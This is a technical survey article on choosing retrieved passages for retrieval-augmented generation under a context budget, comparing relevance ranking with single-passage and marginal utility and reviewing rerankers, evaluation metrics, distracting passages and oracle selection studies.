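# Choosing Passages for Retrieval-Augmented Generation under a Fixed Context Budget: Relevance and Marginal Utility

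## The selection problem and its terms

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a search engine and a language model. The search engine finds passages in a collection of text, such as an encyclopedia or a company's files. The system copies some of those passages into the prompt, the text the model receives, so the model can draw on them when it writes its answer. Without such passages, the model can rely only on what it learned in training, and where that falls short it may give a fluent but false answer.

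The search usually returns more passages than the context budget allows, so the system has to choose either the passages that best match the question or the ones that would most improve the answer. These are often the same passages, but they differ when, for instance, the best matches repeat one another or contain information the model can already supply.

### The pipeline and the budget

A common design has three steps, which *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieve, rerank and truncate. Retrieval quickly searches the whole collection and returns a list of candidates. In the paper's experiments, the collection was the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into about 21 million passages of 100 words, so the search can spend very little computation on each one. Reranking gives every candidate a second, more careful score and sorts the list by it. Truncation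 cuts the sorted list where the budget runs out. The passages above the cut go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer (some papers call it the reader).

If the budget allows five passages, truncation keeps the top five, even if the fifth has a very low score. Some systems therefore also prune, dropping every candidate whose score falls below a threshold, although this may leave part of the budget unused.

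The budget is either a number of passages, M, or a number of tokens, B. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and vendors bill for. Song and colleagues count passages because theirs are all about the same length, so M approximates length in tokens well enough. They keep an optional token limit for collections where lengths vary. A passage count is a poor measure of length when the pieces differ a lot in size. *CURATOR* (2026) selects among single sentences, groups of sentences and table cells, so it counts the tokens in each unit and limits the chosen units to a total of B. Budgets in current work vary widely. *SpectRAG* (2026) fills about 12,000 tokens, typically with 10 to 15 passages, while *CoRA-Bench* (2026) tests selection methods at budgets from 32K to 128K tokens.

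All of these are far below what a current model accepts. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window (the most text the model can handle at once) of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input. Price is one reason to stay below that. OpenAI charges 10 dollars per million input tokens and doubles the rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 12,000 tokens costs 12 cents per question, and one of 900,000 costs 18 dollars. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 8 dollars per million tokens, or 20 cents per million for cached tokens, which the model has already processed in an earlier request. Retrieved passages change from question to question, so caching saves little on them. Longer prompts also take more memory and computation, which lengthens the wait, and the additional passages can mislead the generator.

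### The problem stated formally

Write C for the set of candidates, S for the passages the system chooses from it, and V(S) for the expected quality of the generator's answer when its prompt contains S. The selection problem is then

$$\max_{S \subseteq C} V(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(S) \le B$$

where cost(S) is the total number of tokens in S. A passage budget is the special case in which each passage costs 1 and the limit is M. V belongs to one generator, one question and one prompt format; with a different generator the same passages can have different values. *Context-Picker* (2025) uses a variant that also charges for length. It subtracts from the utility of S a penalty proportional to the size of S, so that a passage has to earn its place even when there is room for it.

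A system answering a real question can't solve this problem directly, because computing V(S) means grading the answer against the correct one, which the system doesn't have. Even if V could be looked up for any set, there would be too many sets to check, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five passages from 100 candidates. *AdaGReS* (2025) notes that maximising its own set objective is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of candidates. It instead uses greedy selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate that brings the largest gain, until no candidate fits or none brings a positive gain.

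### Three scores for one passage

Relevance is how well a passage matches the question. A passage's relevance score for a given question does not depend on which model will read it or what else is in the prompt.

Single-passage utility brings in the generator. It is the quality of the answer with that passage alone, minus the quality of the closed-book answer, the one the generator gives from memory:

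$$u(d) = V(\{d\}) - V(\varnothing)$$

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define utility this way, with accuracy as the measure of quality, and call a passage useful to a model if the difference is positive. They list three conditions for a gain, all of them necessary: the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly on its own, the passage contains information that bears on the question, and the model can understand and apply that information. Relevance covers only the second condition, so an accurate, relevant passage still has zero utility for a model that would have answered correctly without it.

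Marginal utility also brings in the rest of the prompt. It is what passage d adds to a set S that the system has already chosen:

$$\Delta(d \mid S) = V(S \cup \{d\}) - V(S)$$

This number changes whenever S changes, and it can be negative. It equals single-passage utility only when S is empty. Two passages are redundant if together they add less than the sum of their separate gains, and complementary if together they add more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out both effects. They present it as a first step to establish whether utility differs between models before anyone studies combinations of passages.

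The literature uses the word "marginal" loosely. Song and colleagues say that they estimate the marginal utility of a passage, but their method compares the generator's behaviour with one passage against its behaviour with none, so it estimates single-passage utility. *AdaGReS* does compute a gain relative to the passages already chosen, but that gain is in similarity and is not directly tied to answers. It is the candidate's similarity to the question, minus a penalty for its similarity to each chosen passage. This formula can capture redundancy but not complementarity, because each passage already in the set can only lower the score of the next (as long as the similarities are not negative).

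### An invented example

The question, passages and numbers in this example are made up. Someone asks which river runs through the town where the founder of a certain clock company was born. The search returns four passages of 150 tokens each, and the budget is 300 tokens, so two will fit. V(S) is the generator's chance of answering correctly, which is 0.30 with no passages.

Passage A, a history of the company, names the founder's birthplace. With A alone, the chance rises to 0.60, because the generator now has the town and can sometimes name the river from its training. B is a near copy of A from another website. C describes the town and its river but does not mention clocks. Alone, it helps little, because nothing connects the town to the founder. D is a distractor, a passage that looks related but lacks the answer and can mislead the generator. It is about a different clockmaker with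 a similar name, born somewhere else, and it lowers the chance both alone and when added to A.

| Passage | Relevance | Chance of a correct answer with this passage alone | Single-passage utility | Marginal utility once A is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.60 | +0.30 | (already chosen) |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.01 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.10 | below zero |

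A system that ranks by relevance selects A and B, which gives a 0.61 chance of a correct answer. Ranking by single-passage utility selects the same pair because it still counts the content shared by A and B twice. It does score D as harmful, whereas relevance ranking would add D if there were room for a third passage. Greedy selection by marginal utility starts with A, which ties with B on utility but is more relevant, and then chooses the passage that adds the most to A. C adds 0.25 and B adds 0.01, so the system selects A and C, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.85.

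A and B are redundant because together they add 0.31, less than the 0.60 sum of their separate gains. A and C are complementary because their joint gain of 0.55 exceeds the 0.35 sum of their separate gains. The question is a small example of a multi-hop question, whose answer needs facts from two or more documents. If the generator had already learned the rivers of every town in training, C would add nothing to A, and most of the difference between the three scores would disappear.

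### How researchers measure the results

Some measures evaluate the ranking and others evaluate the answer. Ranking measures rely on gold passages, which human annotators have marked as containing the evidence. C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* defines recall as the proportion of relevant material that a system retrieves; recall@k counts only the relevant material in the first k results. It does not measure what reaches the generator. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a gold passage can be retrieved and still be dropped when the system packs the prompt to fit a budget, so the paper also records whether the answer is present in the final context.

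Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@k, also takes account of order. Annotators give each passage a grade g, which is 0 for irrelevant and a higher whole number for a better match. In the form that Song and colleagues use, a passage with grade g at position i in the list earns the credit

$$\frac{2^{g} - 1}{\log_2(1 + i)}$$

DCG@k is the sum of the credits for the first k passages, and NDCG@k is that sum divided by the sum for the best possible ordering. The logarithm reduces the credit for passages further down, and the division puts every question's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

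Both measures can fail to distinguish between selections in the clock example. Suppose annotators give A, B and C a grade of 1, since each contains part of the evidence, and give D a 0. A list that begins with A and B and a list that begins with A and C both have a recall@2 of two thirds and an NDCG@2 of 1. But the generator's chance of answering correctly is 0.61 with A and B and 0.85 with A and C.

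The standard measures for answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers once punctuation and articles are removed. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the predicted answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the prediction. When a question has several references, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. For example, two people in the *SQuAD* data answered "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference, the shorter one scores zero on exact match. P is 1 because all of its words are in the reference, and R is 0.5 because it has two of the reference's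 four words, not counting "the", so F1 is 0.67. Disagreements like this largely explain why human answers on the test set reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1.

Zhang and colleagues use a more lenient test that counts a response as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. A long-winded response that contains the right phrase passes this test but scores low on token F1. The choice of metric affects passage selection because a passage that only makes the generator wordier lowers V(S) under F1 but does not change it under the lenient test.

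### Relevance and usefulness before language models

Information scientists were arguing about matching and usefulness half a century before RAG. In 1971 William Cooper proposed a logical definition of relevance, which van Rijsbergen's chapter explains. A stored sentence is relevant if it belongs to a set of sentences from which the answer follows, but would no longer follow if any member were removed. In the clock example, A and C form such a set, and so do B and C. All three passages are therefore relevant and D is not, but the definition does not settle which to take together. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, a history covering about 160 papers, reports that Goffman argued in 1964 that relevance cannot be a relation between the request and each document separately, and that Wilson noted in 1968 that a document on the right topic may not interest someone who already knows its contents. Cooper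 (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the value a user personally places on a system's output would be a near-ideal measure of retrieval, but conceded that the procedure for eliciting it was impractical. Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, replied that the better measure was the improvement in the user's performance at a task, which is very close to V(S) − V(∅) with a person in place of the generator. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, distinguished topical relevance, which concerns what a text is about, from situational relevance or utility, which concerns its usefulness for the problem at hand, and observed that proposals to replace the first with the second had failed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, attributed the survival of topical relevance to convenience, because annotators can label topics fairly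 easily, whereas usefulness depends on a user's situation and is hard to observe.

Language models are much easier to study than human readers. A researcher can run a model with and without a passage, grade both answers against a reference, and repeat this for thousands of passages, whereas web search engines had to infer usefulness from clicks and reading time. Soergel's measure is therefore routine to compute, at least for questions that already have reference answers. For a new question, the system still has to estimate the gain. The measure also captures the benefit to the model, and only indirectly the benefit to the user. Zhang and colleagues concede in *LLM-Specific Utility* that a passage can support an answer the model would have got right without it, for example by giving the user a source to check. A V(S) that measures only correctness gives such a passage no credit.

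## Ranking passages by relevance

The usual way to fill a context budget is to score every candidate passage for relevance and keep the highest-scoring ones. A relevance scorer takes a question and one or more passages and returns a number for each passage. Scorers differ mainly in how much text the model processes at once, which affects accuracy and the computation required.

### How the scorers work

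BM25, the standard word-matching scorer, needs no neural network. It counts how often the question's words occur in the passage and limits how much repetition and passage length can raise the score.

Embedding similarity compares meanings instead. An encoder model turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two. RepLLaMA, one of the models tested in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), represents each text with 4,096 numbers. The system computes the passage vectors once and stores them, so a new question needs only one encoder run and some fast comparisons. The drawback is that the encoder has to compress each passage before it receives the question. ColBERTv2 reduces this problem by keeping a vector for every token. It finds the most similar passage token for each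 question token and adds up those similarities.

A cross-encoder receives the question and one passage as a single text, so it can compare their words directly. The cross-encoder monoT5, for example, is a language model trained to output "true" for a relevant passage and "false" for an irrelevant one. The passage's score is the probability the model gives to "true". The model has to run again for each passage whenever the question changes, so cross-encoders score only the candidates, not the whole collection. This is still quick with a small model; *Glance* (2026) measured 31 to 60 milliseconds per question.

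Query likelihood reverses the task: the model reads the passage, and the score is how well it then predicts the question. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives the score as the average log probability of the question's tokens,

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log p(q_t \mid q_{<t}, d)$$

where q is the question and q_t its t-th token. The justification is Bayes' rule, p(d | q) = p(q | d) p(d) / p(q). The term p(q) is the same for every candidate. If p(d) is too, meaning that no passage is likelier than another before the question arrives, then ranking by p(q | d) gives the same order as ranking by p(d | q). A language model that reports token probabilities can produce this score without further training. But the answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a passage that merely restates the question can score well.

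A yes/no prompt asks a language model whether a passage is relevant, and the probability of "yes" is the passage's score. monoT5 works in much the same way, but a yes/no prompt can be used with a general model that hasn't been trained to rank passages. Since September 2026, vendors have also offered decision models, which return only a probability for each possible answer. Gruber (2026) tested 19 of them in *Decision Models as Rerankers*. The study's yes/no prompt counts a passage as relevant if it answers, supports or contradicts the query.

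Scoring each passage alone can fail when its meaning depends on the surrounding text. In an example from *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025), several passages each give the birth date of a former student of the same university but call him only "he", so a reranker cannot identify the passage about the man in the question.

List-wise rerankers put many candidate passages into one prompt. The original ones generate the candidates' labels in order from most to least relevant, working through long lists in overlapping windows. Generating the labels is slow, so newer versions derive the ranking from the model's internal values instead. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate a one-token label, runs the model once, and sorts the candidates by each label's score as the first output token. Its 8-billion-parameter model ran 24.5 times faster on web-search questions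 than a list-wise reranker of the same size that generates its ranking.

Scoring candidates together does not always help. On the medical set NFCorpus, *Glance* scored 20 passages better in one shared prompt than in 20 separate calls (NDCG@10 of 0.341 against 0.323), but on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, separate calls were slightly better. Some list-wise models also depend heavily on the order of the candidates. When Gruber shuffled the SciFact candidates, Drex Max v1.1's score fell from 0.525 to 0.180. In a normal pipeline, the first search has already sorted the list, so this dependence does little harm.

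Reasoning rerankers write out their reasoning before judging relevance. Rank1 does this for one passage at a time and ReasonRank for a list. They do well on BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 queries that *QReason* (2026) describes as requiring more than matching words or similar meaning. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) found that Rank1 scored more than twice as high as monoT5 on this benchmark. It is less clear whether the written reasoning causes these gains. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) trained a small model on ReasonRank's data without written reasoning, and the small model beat the 32-billion-parameter ReasonRank on BRIGHT. Meng and colleagues found no clear advantage for Rank1 on keyword searches. In one failure, Rank1 treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single phrase.

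In *Re3Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) used one model to write the reasoning and a second to score each candidate passage by the attention it received from the reasoning's tokens. Their 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.822 NDCG@10 on nine test sets, compared with 0.791 for the strongest rival, which measures attention from the question's tokens instead.

### How good the current rerankers are

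Gruber ran 31 rerankers on the same candidates from 35 test sets in six families. The table gives NDCG@10 for some of the rerankers, and the cost of reranking the candidates for 1,000 questions at list prices. BEIR is a collection of search tasks from several fields.

| Reranker | Type | BEIR | BRIGHT | Mean of six families | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first search only) | | 0.438 | 0.137 | 0.426 | |
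| Voyage Rerank 3 | commercial reranker | 0.543 | 0.233 | 0.540 | $2.84 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | commercial reranker | 0.547 | 0.235 | 0.540 | $5.05 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Rerank 8B | open reranker | 0.552 | 0.205 | 0.536 | $2.80 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | decision model, yes/no | 0.528 | 0.253 | 0.540 | $1.27 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | decision model, list-wise | 0.529 | 0.263 | 0.538 | $0.99 |
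| MiniLM-L6 | small cross-encoder | 0.471 | 0.121 | 0.422 | no list price |

The top models have nearly the same average score, but the dedicated rerankers do better on BEIR and the decision models do better on BRIGHT. MiniLM-L6, a small model that many studies use as their cross-encoder, scores far lower. A very low score on long German documents pulls down its average, but it also trails on English.

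Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the passages being reranked. The decision model Jev 1.14 scored 0.250 on BRIGHT in Gruber's tests and 0.328 in those of Wu and colleagues, who used a slightly different prompt and a much better first search (0.306 without reranking, against 0.137 for Gruber's). Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.369, the best in their comparison, while Qwen3-Reranker-8B lowered the score from 0.306 to 0.272.

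### What the training labels mean

Most of these models learned from relevance labels. Typically, a person or a model reads one question and one passage and records whether, or how well, they match. No generator tries to answer the question, and the label does not depend on what else will be in the prompt. Wu and colleagues trained on rankings by a 27-billion-parameter teacher model, which saw other candidates but still ordered them by relevance.

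The training objective carries this over into the scores. The main loss that Yan and colleagues minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{r_p}}{e^{r_p} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{r_n}}$$

where P is the set of candidates with the label "relevant", N the set of the others, and r a candidate's (rescaled) score. The loss falls when a relevant candidate rises above the irrelevant ones. It never compares two relevant candidates with each other, so training pushes two copies of a good passage to the top together, even though the model reads both in the same prompt. NDCG also gives the second copy full credit, as in the clock example.

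Labels are also imprecise. In Gruber's tests with 2,000-token chunks, each chunk inherits the label of its whole document, so a chunk without the answer can count as relevant. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) replaced benchmark labels with a language model's judgments, which changed how some rerankers ranked against each other. Human judges compared 66 pairs of lists in which one particular reranker's list scored higher than the other under the new measure but lower under the old labels. They preferred that reranker's list 78.8% of the time.

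A model trained on one set of labels may not work as well on another subject. When *SciRet* (2026) ranked scientific papers with a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, a large set of labelled web-search questions, the share of relevant results in the top five fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

### The probability ranking principle

The theoretical argument for ranking by relevance is the probability ranking principle, which Robertson set out in 1977. It holds that a search system serves its user best by listing documents in decreasing order of probability of relevance. As *A Survey of Quantum Theory Inspired Approaches to Information Retrieval* (2020) notes, the principle assumes that a document's relevance does not depend on the other documents.

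With that assumption, the principle solves the selection problem for a budget of M passages of equal length. The value of a set is the sum of the values of its members. If a set leaves out one passage and includes another with a lower probability of relevance, swapping the two raises the sum. The best set is therefore the M passages most likely to be relevant, since it allows no such swap. *A New Ranking Principle for Multimedia Information Retrieval* proves a version of this for a reader who has a fixed amount of time and divides it equally among the documents read.

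Near-duplicate passages violate the independence assumption. In an invented example, passages E and F are copies of each other, each with a 0.6 probability of containing the answer, G has an independent probability of 0.5, and the context has room for two passages. Ranking by probability selects E and F because their expected number of relevant passages is 1.2, compared with 1.1 for E and G. But if E lacks the answer, so does F, so the chance that at least one selected passage contains it is only 0.6. With E and G, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) works through a similar case in which the three most probable documents cover only two subtopics. A more varied list there is worse if the documents are assumed to be independent, but better without that assumption. Methods such as maximal marginal relevance try to correct for this by penalising similarity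 to passages already chosen.

### The case for relevance

Even so, scoring relevance is cheap and can save time. Scoring 100 short web passages with Perplexity Decider v1.2 costs about 0.04 cents per question, while a 12,000-token prompt to GPT-6 Astra costs 12 cents before any output. Reranking can save time if it lets the system give the generator fewer passages. In *RAGMark* (2026), reranking took 24 milliseconds but cut the wait for the first word of the answer from 322 to 165 milliseconds, with almost no change in answer quality.

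Relevance scoring also needs no access to the generator, so a company can replace its generator and keep its reranker. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) used one reranker to reorder the same chunks for four generators and reported better answers overall, but it tested only eight samples per setting.

Finally, relevance is easy to test. Public benchmarks supply the questions, candidate passages and labels, and Gruber's comparison of 31 rerankers would cost $489 at list prices. Testing how useful passages are to a generator requires producing and grading answers, and the results are specific to that generator.

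### What reranking adds to the answers

Reranking can change which passages the generator reads only if there are more candidates than slots. The largest recent gains from reranking are on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed document collection. The generator searches repeatedly and receives five results each time. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) cut each result to 512 tokens and varied the number of candidates per search. Meng and colleagues ran a similar test with shorter passages. The table also includes the cross-encoder baseline of Song and colleagues, who searched once per question.

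| Study | Reranker | Candidates and slots | Generator | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifymoghaddam and Lin | gpt-oss-120b, list-wise | 50 for 5 | gpt-oss-120b | 51.2% correct | 63.4% |
| Sharifymoghaddam and Lin | gpt-oss-20b, list-wise | 50 for 5 | gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% correct | 56.0% |
| Sharifymoghaddam and Lin | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, yes/no | 50 for 5 | gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% correct | 52.9% |
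| Meng and colleagues | monoT5-3B | 50 for 5 | gpt-oss-20b | 57.2% correct | 68.9% |
| Song and colleagues | MiniLM cross-encoder | 5 for 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | F1 0.221 | F1 0.274 |
| Song and colleagues | MiniLM cross-encoder | 5 for 5 | Qwen2.5-7B | F1 0.288 | F1 0.286 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter reranker achieved about four fifths of the gain that gpt-oss-20b got from ranking its own candidates, so most of the benefit did not require a large model. In Meng and colleagues' test, adding candidates improved accuracy with diminishing returns, from 63.1% with 10 candidates to 67.4% with 20 and 68.9% with 50. However, these generators searched more than 20 times per question, so they received far more than five passages in total, and a good early result could also improve later searches.

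Reranking helps much less in ordinary systems that search only once. In *EncouRAGe*, Strich, Scharfenberg and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 27B ten documents chosen from between 10 and 100 candidates, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Only two of the datasets showed meaningful gains, and answer quality mostly stopped improving at about 30 candidates. Reranking made the system two to four times slower. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) reports a gain of about one percentage point on multiple-choice questions, with 1.5 times the computing time.

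Much of the difference probably comes from how well the first search did. For the original BrowseComp-Plus questions, the top five results contained only 14.9% of the evidence documents, and reranking 50 candidates with gpt-oss-120b raised that to as much as 32.2%. In *EncouRAGe*, the first ten results for FeTaQA, a set of questions about tables, already included 92.7% of the gold documents, so a reranker could add little. But the biomedical set started at only 50.1% and still gained little, perhaps partly because of the rerankers. Strich and colleagues suspect that one of the two they used, MiniLM-L6, had not learned to handle documents that mix text and tables. A reranker also has to add information that the first search lacked. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports little effect from a reranker whose similarity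 signal was close to the original search's.

A larger pool can also overload a list-wise reranker. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), answer quality levelled off or fell beyond 30 candidates on one dataset and 40 on another, possibly because the reranker's prompt had become too long.

The benefit of selecting passages also depends on the generator. Li and Ouyang (2025), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, mixed gold passages and distractors in controlled proportions. With a strong generator and a clear task, the share of gold passages in the context mattered most, and filtering out distractors brought limited benefit. Filtering mattered more for weaker generators and ambiguous tasks. The BrowseComp-Plus results are compatible with this because reranking there brought in evidence that the generator would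 otherwise have missed. Even the larger gpt-oss model gained 12 points. None of these studies measured the gain for a generator as strong as the best models of late 2026.

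## How well relevance predicts answer quality

Reranking by relevance improved answers greatly in some of these experiments and barely in others. A more direct test is to give a generator different selections of passages for the same question and check whether the more relevant selections lead to better answers. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, using five datasets and six open generators of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Four of the datasets cover general knowledge, including Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches, and the fifth is biomedical. Relevance predicted answer quality fairly well, but it did not account for how badly some irrelevant passages mislead a generator.

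### How irrelevant passages do harm

Most relevance labels treat all irrelevant passages as equally useless. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how misleading each one is. They show the generator a question and one passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The chance that the generator attempts an answer anyway is

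$$a(d) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, d)$$

where q is the question and d the passage. For an irrelevant passage, this number is its distracting effect. It is near 0 if the generator reliably rejects the passage and near 1 if the generator almost always answers. Computing it is cheap because the generator only has to read the prompt, not write an answer. It does require access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

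One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a distractor for the experiment that mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls its connection to the song a popular misconception. Given the gold passage followed by the distractor, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distracting effect of this passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some generators are easier to mislead than others, but the ranking of passages by distracting effect was much the same across generators.

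Trappolini and colleagues tested how distracting passages affect answers when the right evidence is also in the context. They combined one relevant passage with either four weak distractors (a distracting effect below 0.2) or four hard ones (above 0.8). On NQ, accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the hard distractors. Qwen 7B fell from 87.8% to 78.7%, and Llama 70B, the largest generator, from 90.3% to 83.5%. Ordinary retrieval measures don't reflect this loss, because both contexts have the same recall and precision (the share of selected passages that are relevant), and the same NDCG if the relevant passage is in the same position. Amiraz and colleagues found that even a single hard distractor next to the gold passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points.

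Better search can return irrelevant passages that are more distracting. In the same experiments, the highest-ranked irrelevant passages were the most distracting, and those in the top positions were more distracting after reranking. A reranker places an irrelevant passage near the top only if it resembles an answer, and the same resemblance can mislead the generator. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one hard distractor in the top ten for more than 60% of questions when the search used embeddings. Reranking still helped overall, because it also brought in more relevant passages. With five passages, it raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% after a BM25 search, but only from 68.0% to 68.5% after an embedding search.

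*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random Wikipedia passages, unrelated to the question, to the gold passage could improve accuracy by up to about 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in the original set-up and traced much of it to the prompt and a limit of 15 tokens per answer. Under these restrictions, the generators often broke off mid-answer or declined to answer even with the gold passage in the context, and did so more often when the context was short. In the extreme case, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs with the gold passage alone were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. It answered only 14.6% of questions correctly, compared with 68.7% when 12 random passages were added. After the prompt was revised and the limit raised to 100 tokens, it scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages.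 Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from random passages under a second revised prompt, but the other generators did not. Random text therefore does these generators little harm, but there is no good reason to use part of a context budget on it.

### A score that counts distraction

Trappolini and colleagues extend the distracting effect to a utility score for every passage:

$$s(d) = R(d) \cdot a(d)$$

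R(d) is +1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it is not. A clear, relevant passage that the generator answers from 90% of the time scores +0.9, a relevant but convoluted one that it usually rejects might score +0.2, and a hard distractor might score −0.9. The score assumes that a generator given only a relevant passage either answers correctly or abstains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the reference answers, labeled passages for relevance in four of the datasets; the fifth already had labels.

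This score differs from single-passage utility because it does not subtract the quality of the closed-book answer. The prompt also instructs the generator not to use knowledge from its training. A passage that repeats information the generator learned in training can therefore score close to +1, although its single-passage utility is zero.

The study's measure for a whole context is UDCG, short for utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain. For k passages with scores s₁ to s_k, it is

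$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^{+} + \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^{-}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where s⁺ is the score if it is positive and otherwise 0, and s⁻ is the score if it is negative and otherwise 0. The weight γ is 1/3, so a distractor subtracts a third of what an equally convincing relevant passage adds. The function σ only rescales the result, to between 0.42 and 0.73, and never changes which of two contexts scores higher.

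In a hypothetical context of five passages, one relevant passage scores +0.9 and four weak distractors score −0.1 each. The positive part is 0.9/5 = 0.18, and the negative part is a third of −0.4/5, or about −0.027. They sum to 0.153, which gives a UDCG of 0.538. If the distractors are hard and score −0.9 each, the negative part is −0.24, the sum is −0.06 and UDCG falls to 0.485. In both cases, precision is 0.2, and NDCG is 1 if the relevant passage comes first.

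Like NDCG, UDCG gives full credit to a second copy of a good passage and does not capture complementarity. The labeling instructions also warn against accepting a passage that must be combined with outside knowledge. In the clock example, the passages about the founder and the town's river would probably both be labeled irrelevant and get negative scores, although together they answer the question. Trappolini and colleagues did not test multi-hop questions.

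### Choosing the best five of 25 passages

Trappolini and colleagues compared three kinds of oracle selection to find out how well such scores could work for choosing passages. They retrieved 25 passages for each of 1,000 questions per dataset and selected five by relevance label, by utility score, or by eRAG, an older method that grades the answer the generator gives from each passage alone. The table shows the results for three of the generators, averaged over the five datasets.

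| Generator | Selection by | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | relevance | 73.5% | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 8B | utility score | 75.1% | 20.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama 8B | eRAG | 64.4% | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 70B | relevance | 78.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 70B | utility score | 80.2% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 70B | eRAG | 65.9% | 23.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4B | relevance | 74.2% | 7.6% | 18.2% |
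| Gemma 4B | utility score | 76.0% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 4B | eRAG | 66.6% | 11.7% | 21.7% |

For 87% of the questions, at least one of the 25 passages was relevant, so no selection could lead to more than 87% correct answers. With perfect relevance labels alone, Llama 8B answered 73.5% correctly. Adding the utility score raised this by only 1.6 points but cut wrong answers by more than half, mostly by turning them into abstentions. Across all six generators, correct answers rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points and wrong answers fell by 4.6 to 7.3 points. The benefit of the utility score therefore depends mostly on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which differs between, for example, a medical reference tool and a trivia game.

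The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of relevance labels, because both methods had to fill all five slots. When the relevant passages ran out, selection by relevance added the irrelevant passages with the highest retrieval scores, which tend to be the most distracting, while selection by utility added the least distracting ones. A system with perfect relevance labels could leave those slots empty. Trappolini and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the utility score's advantage would remain.

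### Why eRAG did badly

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) introduced eRAG, which labels each passage with the quality of the answer the generator gives when that passage is its only context. Subtracting the quality of the closed-book answer from this label would give single-passage utility. The closed-book answer is the same for every passage, so eRAG ranks the candidates for a question exactly as single-passage utility does, which makes its poor result surprising.

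In the oracle test, only 71% to 77% of the contexts that eRAG selected contained a relevant passage, compared with 87% for the other two methods. Trappolini and colleagues give two reasons: eRAG does not account for the harm distractors cause, and they had graded its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. ROUGE-L is never negative, so a passage that leads to a confident wrong answer can't score below one that leads the generator to abstain, and it may score higher. For example, if the right answer is "12 May 1964", the wrong answer "3 May 1971" scores higher than an abstention because it contains "May". The result may therefore reflect the use of ROUGE-L more than the value of testing passages on the generator.

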